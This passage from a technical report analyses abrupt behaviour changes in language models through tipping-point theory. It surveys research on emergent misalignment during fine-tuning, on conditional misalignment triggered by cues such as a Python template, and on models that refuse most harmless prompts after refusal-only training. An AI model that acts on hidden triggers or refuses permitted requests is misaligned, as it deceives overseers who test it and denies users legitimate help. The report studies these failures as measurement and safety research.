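where L is the strength of the preference. At L = 4 and T = 1, the text has two modes, in each of which one token makes up 98% of the text. At T = 1.5 the figure is 89%, and at T = 2 the two modes merge into an even mixture. Warming from 1 to 1.5 therefore makes random switches between the modes more frequent, both because the draws scatter more and because the modes have moved closer together. Above T = 2 there is nothing left to switch between. A switch at a constant temperature of 1.5 would be N-tipping, whereas the merger at 2 is a safe bifurcation.

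Temperature has a similar double effect in groups of agents. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes such groups by two numbers, one for how strongly the agents influence each other and one for their built-in bias. Raising the temperature reduced both, at rates that differed between models. In Phi-4-mini, the result closely resembled a critical point in a standard model of magnets, but only because the bias faded quickly.

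Fine-tuning can change how a model responds to noise. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) compared the accuracy of models at temperatures between 0.7 and 1.3. Some models kept their accuracy across that range and others lost it, and post-training the same base model differently halved its sensitivity to temperature. Default temperatures also vary. The settings file for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct specifies 0.6, while llama.cpp, a popular program for running such models, uses 0.8. A user who moves the same weights from one program to another may therefore change the temperature without noticing.

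### Is there a critical temperature?

Several groups have looked for a *phase transition*, a sharp change in the statistics of generated text at a particular temperature. An early and influential study is *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* by Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2026), first posted in 2024. They generated texts with Pythia-160M, replaced each word with its part of speech, and measured how strongly the parts of speech were correlated at different distances in the text.

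At a temperature of 0.4, the correlation levelled off above zero because the text kept repeating itself. At 1.6 it faded quickly. Near 1 it fell as a power of the distance, with an exponent of about −0.2, and natural languages show a similar power law. Below a temperature of 1, the sum of the correlations kept growing with the length of the text, but above 1 it did not, which is evidence of a real transition. The transition was absent in untrained versions of the model and appeared after roughly 100 training steps, so it depends on the weights.

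In *Generative Criticality in Large Language Model Temperature Scaling*, Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 texts at each temperature with Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion weights. They calculated how strongly the fluctuations at different positions in the text were related, and found that this measure peaked sharply at a different temperature, about 1.4. At a true critical point, the measure would grow without limit. Their fitted exponent is only about 0.1, so halving the distance to the critical temperature raises the measure by 7%. With texts of about 300 tokens, such slow growth is hard to distinguish from a finite peak. Ruan and colleagues also caution that physicists developed these methods for systems in equilibrium, and text generation is not an equilibrium process.

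The reported critical temperatures differ. *States of LLM-generated Texts and Phase Transitions between them* (2025) gives about 0.8. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) found two transitions for one prompt in Pythia-70M, at about 0.02 and 0.5, and a strong dependence on the prompt. It also found a transition in a simple program that draws each word according to its overall frequency, regardless of the other words. A sharp response to temperature therefore doesn't require interaction between words, let alone an attractor.

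The test itself can also produce a transition. *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure* (2026) reports a very sharp change near a temperature of 0.44 when a model's output was fed back to it in a particular arrangement. The transition disappeared when the same model was tested with a different arrangement.

Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, showed that power-law correlations are not enough to establish a critical temperature. They built an artificial language in which a fixed tree of rules generates each text, much as a topic divides into subtopics and then into words. Because they knew the rules, they could calculate the exact probability of every next token and sample at any temperature without training a model. The correlations followed a power law at every temperature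 they tried, without levelling off at low temperature or clearly switching to rapid decay at high temperature.

A power law near T = 1 therefore does not prove that there is a critical temperature, since a tree-like structure can also produce a power law. But this does not refute Nakaishi and colleagues, who also found that the correlations behaved differently above and below the transition. The artificial language did not reproduce that difference, so in real models it must come from something the language lacks, perhaps imperfect learning or the structure of the network.

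A real transition of this kind would change the long-run distribution of texts as the temperature varies. This is the other meaning of "noise-induced transition" that Feudel warned about, not N-tipping. It could not explain why a model at constant temperature suddenly changes its tone mid-conversation.

### Rounding errors as noise

Setting the temperature to zero removes sampling noise but not quite all noise. Computers round each sum, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

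Companies that run language models process many users' requests together in a batch. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that results differ because the size of the batch affects how the chips divide up long sums, and the resulting small differences pass through the layers and from token to token. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) reports Thinking Machines' argument that each calculation can be exactly repeatable for a given batch. The output still varies because the user doesn't control which other requests are in the batch, so those requests are in effect a source of noise.

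*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that under greedy decoding, this noise matters only when two tokens have almost the same score. Such near-ties are more common than they sound. In the low-precision format bfloat16, neighbouring numbers near 20 are 0.125 apart, so rounding can reverse the order of two tokens even if one should be several per cent more probable than the other. Once the chosen token differs, the two texts can diverge completely. Jones's chaotic loops amplified the same kind of error, while most of the periodic ones damped it.

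*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) ran greedy decoding in 12 setups that differed in chip type, number of chips and batch size. For one reasoning model with seven billion weights, accuracy on a mathematics competition varied with a standard deviation of up to 9 percentage points in bfloat16, but the variation almost vanished with 32-bit numbers.

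*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measures the shifts in token probabilities and points out that they may also affect results above temperature zero. With ordinary sampling, however, a shift of 0.01 in one score changes a token's odds by only 1% at T = 1, which is small compared with the randomness of the draw. Rounding is mainly a problem when a tester uses greedy decoding to rule out chance. A change that persists in a single greedy run could still come from rounding that flipped a near-tie, and the tester has to repeat the run with different batches or at higher precision to exclude this.

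## Abrupt behaviour changes between fine-tuning checkpoints

When a model starts producing hostile text partway through fine-tuning, B-tipping is an obvious possible cause, because the weights drift slowly while the behaviour seems to jump. A stable kind of text may have vanished from the generation loop, or a slow change in the data mix or learning rate may have removed the loss valley the weights were in. The first explanation is usually more plausible, because most fine-tuning runs keep the data mix constant.

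However, researchers rarely test checkpoints for an attractor. They measure how often a behaviour occurs at each one, and a jump in that rate can have several causes. The fine-tuning studies do not use the tipping scheme, so the classifications below are this report's.

### What checkpoint tests have measured

*Emergent Misalignment* (Park, Chauhan and Liu, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA and tested it every two training steps, which is unusually often. The training examples were medical or mathematical, and each kind came in normal, mildly misaligned and strongly misaligned versions. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for hallucination (made-up facts) and for "evil" (seeking to harm or manipulate).

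On the misaligned medical data, the hallucination score began to rise at step 2 and the evil score at steps 14 to 16, within the first 4% of training. By step 20, the evil score had reached 31 in the mild run and 47 in the strong one. On the mathematical data, the hallucination score rose above 60, but the evil score stayed close to zero.

The strong run went from the first signs of malice to a score of 47 in about six steps, which could have looked like a single jump if checkpoints had been less frequent. The abstract of *Emergent Misalignment* calls the change gradual and recommends hallucination as an early warning, with a lead of 18 to 22 checkpoints. That would be 36 to 44 steps, but hallucination and malice began only 12 to 14 steps apart. The order in which the two traits appear is therefore better established than the time between them.

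Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, looked for warning signs of misalignment in the model's internal state. Every ten steps, they measured how far this state had moved along seven directions, such as honesty and power-seeking, and used this to predict the misalignment rate. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, the monitor flagged four before the first dangerous checkpoint, 16 at that checkpoint and four after it. The monitor detects misalignment with little compute, but it seldom gives advance warning.

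Models with a large internal shift did not always misbehave. Training on safe answers to questions about extreme sports moved the Llama model's internal state 72% as far as training on dangerous answers to the same questions. Yet none of the four models trained on safe answers had a misalignment rate above 0.5%.

The same study shows how much checkpoint spacing affects whether a change looks abrupt. With LoRA, the internal drift built up over about 60 steps, whereas with full fine-tuning it was complete by step 10. Checkpoints ten steps apart would therefore show a gradual change with LoRA and an abrupt one with full fine-tuning. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports 22 runs that weakened a model's refusals. In these runs, an internal measure of how well the model separated harmful from harmless requests had typically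 fallen to 0.50 of its original value by the first reading, at step 25, and to 0.45 by the end, at step 200. Because nearly all of the change happened before the first reading, it is impossible to tell whether it was abrupt or gradual.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* counts a checkpoint as safe if a model trained on insecure code does not differ significantly from one trained on secure code, and it reports the last such checkpoint. The late onset of misalignment it finds therefore depends partly on how many answers are compared. With 720 answers from each model, a difference becomes significant at about 0.1 standard deviations, and ten times as many answers would lower this to 0.03. If misalignment grew in a straight line from the start, the larger sample would make the onset appear about three times earlier, with no change in the model's behaviour. However, the curve for one DeepSeek-V3.1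 run does stay flat until step 8 of 40 and then worsens sharply.

### Do different training schedules lead to different states?

If the training loop had two valleys at the same settings, one aligned and one misaligned, some runs might learn the training data equally well but end up in different valleys. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for such runs in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice for about 300 steps, using 29 learning-rate schedules according to the abstract. Some schedules lowered the rate smoothly, some restarted it, and others raised and lowered it in cycles.

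They then searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. The largest alignment advantage in such a pair was 18.8 points out of 100 with 24 everyday user questions, 4.1 points with 200 questions, and 2.1 points with 320 questions about harmfulness. The 18.8-point gap, which could have suggested a separate, better-behaved state, was mostly an effect of asking too few questions.

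Across several models and datasets, misalignment usually rose steadily as the training loss fell, with some fluctuations. This counts against an easily reached second valley in this setting, but Zhang and colleagues note that the runs may have reached different valleys that all produce misalignment. The experiment also did not test for a fold in the generation loop, because a fold could occur at the same training loss in every run.

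### Training a model back and forth

In *An Emergent Mirage* (July 2026), Rao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky and a safe answer. In one series of runs, they trained the model on risky answers to make it misaligned, then on safe answers to make it behave well again, and then on risky answers once more (bad-good-bad). The other series reversed the order (good-bad-good). They did this with a single rank-1 adapter and with a larger set of adapters spread through the network.

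Behaviour was measured with eight harmless questions, each asked 50 times at temperature 1. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold was there to exclude gibberish.

Misalignment rose sharply as soon as the risky training began, then dropped within five steps (40 examples) of the switch to safe training. In the bad-good-bad runs, the model then stayed aligned despite further training on the risky answers. This looked like hysteresis, because the same data had corrupted the original model.

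But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the realigned model became misaligned again under risky training, and most of the apparent rapid realignment disappeared. They saw similar trends with medical advice. Much of the apparently lasting change of state therefore came from a superficial difference between the datasets.

They also looked for an internal transition that Turner and colleagues reported in 2025. At each training step, the method draws two arrows from the adapter's current position, one to where it was five steps earlier and one to where it will be five steps later. The cosine similarity of the arrows is −1 if the adapter's path is straight and +1 if it doubles back, so a sudden rise means a sharp turn.

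In the first risky phase, a spike appeared at about step 200, but it did not recur in the two later phases, and Rao and colleagues found no connection between it and the misalignment rate. The similarity rose and fell repeatedly in every phase, whether the model was getting better or worse. The size of the updates also showed no clear transition, apart from a peak near step 200 that Rao and colleagues considered spurious.

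These results undermine two arguments for a sharp change of state: that a few examples reliably switch a model back, and that a turn in the adapter's path marks the moment of misalignment. They do not refute emergent misalignment, which the study reproduced. They also do not rule out the transition that Turner and colleagues reported, because the new experiments used one base model and mainly one dataset. The comparison with behaviour is also imprecise, because the spike came from a single-adapter run, while the misalignment curve that Rao and colleagues compared it with came from the larger set of adapters.

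The missing internal transition is little evidence for or against B-tipping in the generation loop. In the double well, the valley vanishes when the tilt h passes 0.385, even if h rises at a constant rate. Similarly, a stable kind of text could disappear while the weights move in a straight line, so a fold doesn't require a turn in their path. Nor is such a turn evidence of a fold.

Eight questions are also too few to describe the shape of a change. If the answers to one of them go from all harmless to all misaligned, the overall rate jumps by 12.5 percentage points. Sampling fifty answers per question reduces the random error in each rate but does not make the eight questions more representative.

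### Comparing whole output distributions

A tester who counts misaligned answers has to decide in advance what to look for. In *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024), Arnold and colleagues proposed a method that doesn't require this. It compares the probabilities of all the model's possible outputs before a given point in training with their probabilities afterwards.

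One measure of the difference between two distributions p and q is the total variation distance,

D = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|,

where the sum runs over all possible outputs x. Suppose that one checkpoint answers "yes" with a probability of 0.9 and "no" with 0.1, and the next gives 0.6 and 0.4. The distance is then ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. Identical distributions have a distance of 0, and distributions with no output in common have a distance of 1.

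To find rapid changes, the method takes each point between neighbouring checkpoints, averages the distributions of the L checkpoints before it and of the L checkpoints after it, and calculates the distance between the two averages. A peak in this distance marks a candidate transition. There are too many possible texts to list, so the method estimates the distance from texts sampled from each checkpoint, using the model's own probabilities for them. Arnold and colleagues mostly used a related measure of how well an ideal observer could tell from one text which side of the point it came from.

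They first tried the method on the prompt "T is larger than 42. True or False?", with different numbers in place of T. For an instruction-tuned Mistral model, the measure peaked at 42, where the right answer changes. When the prompt was just a number, the measure peaked between 2020 and 2021 for the Pythia models. Their output did change there, probably because their tokenizer encodes numbers just below 2021 as one token and larger ones as two.

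They then applied the method to the original training of a Pythia model, with checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. Comparing one checkpoint on each side (L = 1) on seven very short prompts gave peaks near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. At each peak, the output changed at one checkpoint and returned almost to its earlier form at the next, so the peaks did not separate two lasting kinds of behaviour. Averaging over six checkpoints on each side suppressed these outliers but left a broader peak near step 80,000, at about the time the weights in one layer also changed quickly. Some peaks depended on the prompt, so a model may learn different things rapidly at different times.

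*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that in five runs of small models trained from scratch, several measures of the generated text changed abruptly in the same period, while the training loss stayed smooth. One measure, the average length of correct words, rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The paper cites this agreement between measures as evidence that the change is not an artefact of one of them. That is reasonable, but all the measures describe the same text, so a steep but continuous change in the text would also move them together.

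The most relevant later result on emergent misalignment is from Arnold and Lörch in 2025. According to the summary in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, changes in alignment made up only about 3% of the total change in behaviour, and alignment deteriorated last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. A peak in the distance between output distributions could therefore mark when a model starts to write differently, before it starts to give harmful answers.

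### How smooth drift can look abrupt

**The softmax makes a straight line steep.** Suppose that a reply can begin with either a helpful or a hostile token, and let the gap g be the hostile token's score minus the helpful one's. At temperature 1, the probability of the hostile token is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−g)).

If training raises g by 0.1 per step, it takes 80 steps to go from −4 to 4. The gap changes at the same speed throughout, but the behaviour does not:

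| Score gap | Hostile at temperature 1 | Hostile at temperature 0.5 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | 0.03% | never |
| −2 | 11.9% | 1.8% | never |
| −1 | 26.9% | 11.9% | never |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | tie |
| 1 | 73.1% | 88.1% | always |
| 2 | 88.1% | 98.2% | always |
| 4 | 98.2% | 99.97% | always |

At temperature 1, the middle 40 steps account for about four-fifths of the change, and at 0.5 the rise is steeper. Each value of the gap gives one pair of probabilities, and lowering the gap again would reverse the change along the same curve, so no attractor has vanished.

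When answers are long, a small change in log-probability per token can greatly change how often a model gives each one. For example, a model might choose between two fixed answers of 100 tokens each, one of them hostile. If the hostile answer's average log-probability per token rises from 0.04 below the other's to 0.04 above it, the total gap goes from −4 to 4, and the hostile share again goes from 1.8% to 98.2%. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) uses such a per-token difference to measure how far fine-tuning has shifted a model towards misaligned answers. On this measure, the change in the example would be only 0.08. The paper notes that the measure does not directly estimate how often a model produces misaligned text, and it samples free answers separately to estimate that.

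Score gaps might also explain why hallucination came before malice in Park and colleagues' medical runs. If two gaps rise by 0.25 per step, one that starts at −1 reaches zero after four steps, and one that starts at −4 reaches zero after sixteen. Park and colleagues suggest that safety training suppresses malice more strongly than hallucination, which would give malice a lower starting gap. This explanation does not require a threshold in the weights, but nobody has measured the gaps in these runs.

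Comparing output distributions does not remove the problem. When the gap changes by one unit between checkpoints, the total variation distance is 0.03 from −4 to −3 but 0.24 from −0.5 to 0.5. The method would therefore find a clear peak in the middle of this steady drift. The peak correctly marks where the output changes fastest, but it does not show whether an attractor disappeared.

Greedy decoding switches from the helpful token to the hostile one when the gap crosses zero. A shift from −0.01 to 0.01 is enough to change the choice every time, whereas under sampling at temperature 1 it raises the hostile share by only half a percentage point. If the first token determines the rest of the reply, the entire greedy answer changes too. Greedy decoding therefore removes sampling noise, but it can turn a small change in the gap into an abrupt change in output.

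A test that compares probabilities without generating text can produce the same step. The benchmark in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* includes optional tests that count a model as preferring misalignment whenever the misaligned answer is more probable than the aligned one. These tests score a gap of 0.01 the same as a gap of 4. The study's own results come from freely generated answers.

**A judge's cut-off can make a gradual change look abrupt.** Suppose a model's average alignment score slowly falls from 36 to 24 on a 100-point scale, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 3 around the average. If answers below 30 count as misaligned, the measured rate of misalignment rises from 2% to 98%. The less individual scores vary, the more abrupt this rise looks.

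*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested how much its results depended on the cut-off by calculating misalignment rates from the same scores with cut-offs from 20 to 40. After a further stage of training, the rate fell by an average of 1.6 percentage points with a cut-off of 20 and 6.7 with a cut-off of 40, but it fell in at least 96% of the 75 runs at every cut-off. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, average scores and rates based on a cut-off also gave the same classification of which of 23 runs showed emergent misalignment. A cut-off can therefore correctly show whether a model got worse but distort how suddenly it did.

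Rao and colleagues doubt that alignment has any smooth, well-calibrated measure, because judges' scores are coarse and toxicity classifiers are unreliable. Score gaps are continuous, but they cover only the answers the tester thought to compare.

### When a steep change matters anyway

A developer may reasonably not care whether a fold caused the change if the model becomes unusable within ten steps. For example, in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) trained five models only on refusals of harmful requests and tested them on 10,823 harmless prompts. Llama-3-8B refused 10.6% of the harmless prompts before training and more than 80% by step 10. Two other models also passed 80% by step 10, and the remaining two did so by step 30.

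An assistant that refuses four out of five harmless requests has failed, whether a bifurcation or noise caused the change. Frequent checkpoints and early stopping help in both cases, but the cause matters for predicting and repairing the failure.

A developer can forecast a sharp change in behaviour if the score gap is rising steadily. Gaps of −4, −3 and −2 at successive checkpoints lie on a straight line that reaches zero two checkpoints later, although the corresponding rates at temperature 1 (1.8%, 4.7% and 11.9%) look like the start of explosive growth. A steep, smooth change can also be reversed in small steps, because moving the weights slightly back lowers the rate slightly. After a fold with hysteresis, a small step back would not restore the old behaviour if the system were still in its new state.

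Another of Zbib and colleagues' runs suggests that excessive refusal can decrease as the same training continues, without a return to earlier weights. They trained the Arabic model ALLaM on a mixture of 70% helpful answers and 30% refusals. Its refusal rate on harmless prompts fell from 39.9% at checkpoint 50 to 19.5% at checkpoint 200, while it continued to refuse more than 92% of harmful ones.

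### Changes that standard prompts miss

All these curves depend on the prompts the tester chose. The abstract of *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that just lengthening the test prompts substantially changed the measured misalignment of Qwen-2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights. A change can also go undetected with some prompts.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that behave well on standard questions but badly when a prompt resembles the harmful part of their training data. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They asked the standard questions with and without a system prompt telling the model to answer inside a Python template. Without the template, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. With the template,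 the rate was 22.3% for a model trained on only 20% insecure code.

A cue unrelated to code can also trigger misaligned answers. GPT-4o was fine-tuned on recipes, 20% of which were for poisonous fish dishes and the rest harmless. It then gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

A developer who tests only with standard prompts would conclude that fine-tuning had changed nothing. Months later, a user who asks for a Python string could see what looks like a sudden change in behaviour, although the weights have not changed since training. The prompt has only put the text in a different starting state, so the change is neither B-tipping nor N-tipping.

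The study also found that, with the Python template, GPT-4o's overall misalignment rose steadily as the share of insecure code increased. But on some questions misalignment appeared abruptly above a certain share, and on others it peaked at an intermediate share and then declined. The researchers trained six models on each of three mixtures, and the difference between peak and trough was too large to attribute to noise.

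B-tipping in the training loop could produce an abrupt rise above a certain share, but so could a score gap that crosses zero. Each point on these curves also came from a separate training run that started from the original model. A search for a vanishing valley would require following one model while slowly changing its data mix, which nobody did.

Hidden misalignment also complicates claims of recovery. When the researchers trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations, misaligned answers to the standard questions nearly disappeared. The rate was about ten times as high with the Python template as without it, but still only 0.41%. Rao and colleagues judged realignment by eight questions without such cues, so their models may have recovered less completely than the curves suggest. Testing whether a change has been reversed requires prompts that resemble the harmful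 training data as well as prompts that do not.

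## Thresholds and random escape in the training process itself

Without an experiment that slowly changes one model's data mix, evidence about B-tipping in the training loop must come from simpler systems, whose state is the weights or a few numbers that represent them. Most of the researchers do not use the tipping scheme, so the classifications here are this report's.

### A router that collapses onto one expert

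Many large language models contain *mixture-of-experts* layers, in which a small *router* sends each token to one or a few of several sub-networks, called experts. Training can go wrong when the router sends nearly every token to one expert and leaves the others idle. *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (Kiselev, 2026) shows how this could happen suddenly with two experts.

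In Kiselev's model each expert has a score, and the router chooses between them at random with softmax probabilities. The chosen expert's score rises a little, so the router becomes more likely to choose it again. Meanwhile both scores decay towards zero, and an outside bias, such as a skew in the data, may favour one expert. If the steps are small, the difference y between the scores follows

dy/dt = a tanh(y/2T) − γy + h.

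Here a is the strength of the reinforcement, γ the rate of decay, h the bias, and T the router's temperature, which is separate from the text-sampling temperature. The term u = tanh(y/2T) is the first expert's share of the tokens minus the second's.

Without bias, an even split is an equilibrium. For small y, tanh(y/2T) is about y/2T, so y changes at a rate of (a/2T − γ)y. A small imbalance dies out if a is below 2γT and grows if a is above it. Above this threshold, there are two stable states, each favoring a different expert. With a = 4 and γ = T = 1, the favored expert receives 98% of the tokens.

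A changing bias then leads to a fold. Suppose the first expert dominates and h slowly falls, which favours the second. This pattern disappears when dy/dt and its slope in y are both zero. The slope is zero when 2(1 − u²) = 1, so u = 0.707 and y = 1.763. Setting dy/dt to zero then gives h = 1.763 − 2.828, or about −1.07. Backour's two-token equation has the same resting points, so its fold lies at the same distance from zero.

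At the fold the first expert still receives 85% of the tokens, but just beyond it that share drops below 1%. If a developer then removes the bias, the second expert still receives 98% of the tokens, and the first takes over again only when h exceeds 1.07. The split does not return to even while a stays at 4. A load-balancing penalty of strength ρ lowers a to a − ρ, so a penalty of 2 or more eliminates both folds in this example.

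This is B-tipping in the strict sense, and Kiselev's simulations of random routing reproduced the hysteresis. The evidence from trained networks is weaker. In a small network that classified handwritten digits, a bias made the router collapse and lowered accuracy, and a load-balancing penalty reduced both effects. But that network sends each image to a single expert, and Kiselev notes that such hard choices can make a collapse practically irreversible even without a fold. None of the experiments used a language model, and Kiselev assumes the reinforcement rule instead of deriving it from gradient descent.

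### When the learning rate is too large

Training can also lose stability because it moves in separate steps. Near the bottom of a valley the loss is roughly quadratic, L = cθ²/2, where c is the curvature. Its slope is cθ, so one step of gradient descent gives

θ → θ − ηcθ = (1 − ηc)θ.

The weights approach the bottom only if 1 − ηc lies between −1 and 1, so c must be below 2/η. For a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20. At c = 19, each step multiplies θ by −0.9, so the weights overshoot the bottom but end up closer to it. At c = 21, the factor is −1.1, so each step leaves them further away.

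In a real network the curvature differs between directions, and the largest value matters for stability. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) describes how, at a fixed learning rate η, the largest curvature rises during training until it reaches 2/η and then stays there, while the loss fluctuates from step to step but falls in the long run. On a pure quadratic the weights would diverge, so the shape of the loss further from the bottom must prevent this.

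Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, works this out for the loss (x² − 1)²/4, which is the untilted double well plus a constant. Each step takes x to x − ηx(x² − 1). The curvature at both valley floors is 2, so they lose stability at η = 1. The later changes also happen at definite learning rates:

| Learning rate η | Long-run motion |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Rest at a valley floor |
| 1 to 1.236 | Alternation between two points in one valley |
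| 1.236 to about 1.302 | Cycles of 4, 8, 16 and more points |
| About 1.302 to 1.598 | Irregular motion within one valley, with some periodic stretches |
| 1.598 to 2 | Crossings between the valleys become possible |
| Above 2 | The bounded region breaks up and most paths escape |

At η = 1.1, for example, x alternates between 0.81 and 1.12. The curvature is 0.99 at one point and 2.74 at the other, on either side of the limit of 1.82.

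Hofmann therefore calls the edge of stability the first bifurcation of the training map rather than a breakdown of training. *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) treats it as a *flip* bifurcation, in which a stable resting point gives way to an alternation between two points. In Hofmann's double well, the bifurcation is also safe, because the swings grow from zero as η passes 1 and shrink again if η falls back. Crossing this threshold would not by itself make a model's behaviour change abruptly.

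The threshold at 1.598 is more dangerous. Below it, weights that have settled into irregular motion in one valley stay in that valley. Above it, they can cross to the other, even though both valleys still exist and there is no noise. Someone who saw only the irregular crossings might mistake them for N-tipping.

It is also unclear what counts as the parameter, because a developer sets the learning rate but the curvature depends on the weights. When the learning rate is fixed and the curvature rises to the limit, the state has moved to the threshold by itself, whereas B-tipping requires an outside parameter to drift. Hofmann leaves open why the curvature rises and does not present these models as realistic networks.

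In experiments on a small transformer, Farid found several curvatures 5 to 14% above 2/η while training continued, so exceeding this limit does not mean that a collapse is imminent. Small batches complicate the measurement further because the curvature measured on batches then stays at the limit while the curvature of the loss on the full dataset stays below it, according to findings cited in *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026). The paper also cites work on recurrent networks, which feed their internal state back into themselves. Training moved their weights across bifurcations of the networks' own dynamics, which can explain sudden jumps in the loss.

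### Batch noise as a random force

Whether random batches can cause N-tipping depends on how strong their noise is. If the slope of the loss varies between examples with variance C, its average over a batch of B examples has an error with variance C/B. Each update multiplies this error by η. To compare the weights with the ball, let each step last η units of time, so that one unit contains 1/η steps. The noise then adds a variance of

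(1/η) × η² × C/B = ηC/B

per unit of time. In the double well the kicks add 2D, so D = ηC/2B.

With η = 0.02, C = 16 and B = 32, D is 0.005, and the average wait in the untilted double well is 2.3 × 10²² time units. Doubling the learning rate or halving the batch size doubles D and cuts the wait to about 3 × 10¹¹ time units. Doubling the learning rate also halves the number of steps per time unit, because it speeds up the systematic movement as well as strengthening the noise.

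This calculation treats C as a constant, but the noise depends on the weights. In Kiselev's router, for example, if the router chooses an expert independently for each of B tokens, the measured load difference has a variance of (1 − u²)/B. That is 1/B at an even split but only 0.083/B when one expert receives 98% of the tokens. A collapsed router therefore produces much less of the noise that might let it escape.

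*Power-law escape rate of SGD* (2021) derives a different escape law for such noise (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is training with random batches). Suppose the noise strength is proportional to the loss, D = kL. The barrier height divided by D in Kramers' exponent becomes the sum of dL/kL along the climb, which is ln(L_pass/L_min)/k. The wait then grows as a power of a ratio,

(L_pass/L_min)^(1/k),

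where L_min is the loss at the valley floor and L_pass the loss at the lowest pass. In the paper's full result the exponent is B/(ηc) + 1 − n/2, where c is the curvature in the direction of escape and n is the number of directions with strong curvature.

Two barriers of equal height can therefore trap the weights for very different lengths of time. With an exponent of 10, a climb from a loss of 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the escape time by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, while a climb from 1.0 to 1.1 multiplies it by only 2.6. As the loss at the bottom of the valley approaches zero, the escape time approaches infinity. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) likewise finds that noise in a given direction vanishes once the network has learned it, unless the training labels are noisy. If fine-tuning behaves the same way, a model that fits its examples almost perfectly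 has little chance of leaving its valley at random.

Escape also depends on the direction of the noise. *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018) measures how strongly noise initially pushes the weights uphill by multiplying the curvature in each direction by the noise variance there and adding the results. For two directions with curvatures of 100 and 1 and a total variance of 2, evenly divided noise gives 101. Putting 99% of the variance in the steep direction gives about 198, while putting 99% in the flat one gives about 4.

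Other theories change further assumptions:

- *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) takes the size of the steps into account. Multiplying the whole loss by a constant leaves the escape rate unchanged in a continuous-time theory but raises it when the steps are finite. The larger loss has more curvature, which brings it closer to the limit of 2/η.
- *Convergence, Sticking and Escape* (2025) reviews theories in which rare kicks are very large. The time spent in a valley then depends on its width, because one kick can carry the weights out, as in Feudel's shock-driven tipping.
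- *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes* (2025) replaces the barrier height with a *quasi-potential*, which measures how unlikely the noise would have to be along the easiest route.

The experiments also show that a long plateau followed by a sudden improvement does not prove random escape. The strongest evidence for random escape comes from the deep linear networks in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*. At the same settings, networks that started outside the metastable state learned quickly, while those that started inside it were delayed. In *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026), by contrast, raising the learning rate, and with it the noise, delayed a network's exit from its plateau by a factor of up to 3.6. If the network had needed noise to escape, one would expect more noise to shorten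 the plateau.

*The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory* (2026) separates the two effects of the learning rate in a small recall task. In its fitted law, larger steps help the network escape, but the stronger noise they bring hinders it. The net exponent for the learning rate is 3.04 − 2 × 1.65 = −0.26, so changing the rate has little overall effect.

Random movement between valleys may also stop early. *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) found that networks could move between valleys only for a limited time, and that stronger noise extended this time. None of these escape experiments involved fine-tuning a large language model.

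### How an average over runs hides two outcomes

A *random seed* is the number that determines a program's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. Researchers often repeat training with several seeds and report the average. Suppose five of ten fine-tuned models give harmful answers 2% of the time and the other five do so 42% of the time. The average is 22%, although no model is close to that. If a change in the data mix moves models into the worse group one at a time, the average rises by only 4 points each time, so its curve looks smooth even though each model jumps from 2% to 42%.

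In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers and tested them on longer numbers than those in training. At many model sizes, the runs fell into groups, with some succeeding and others failing. The most common result jumped at a certain size, but the average rose more gradually.

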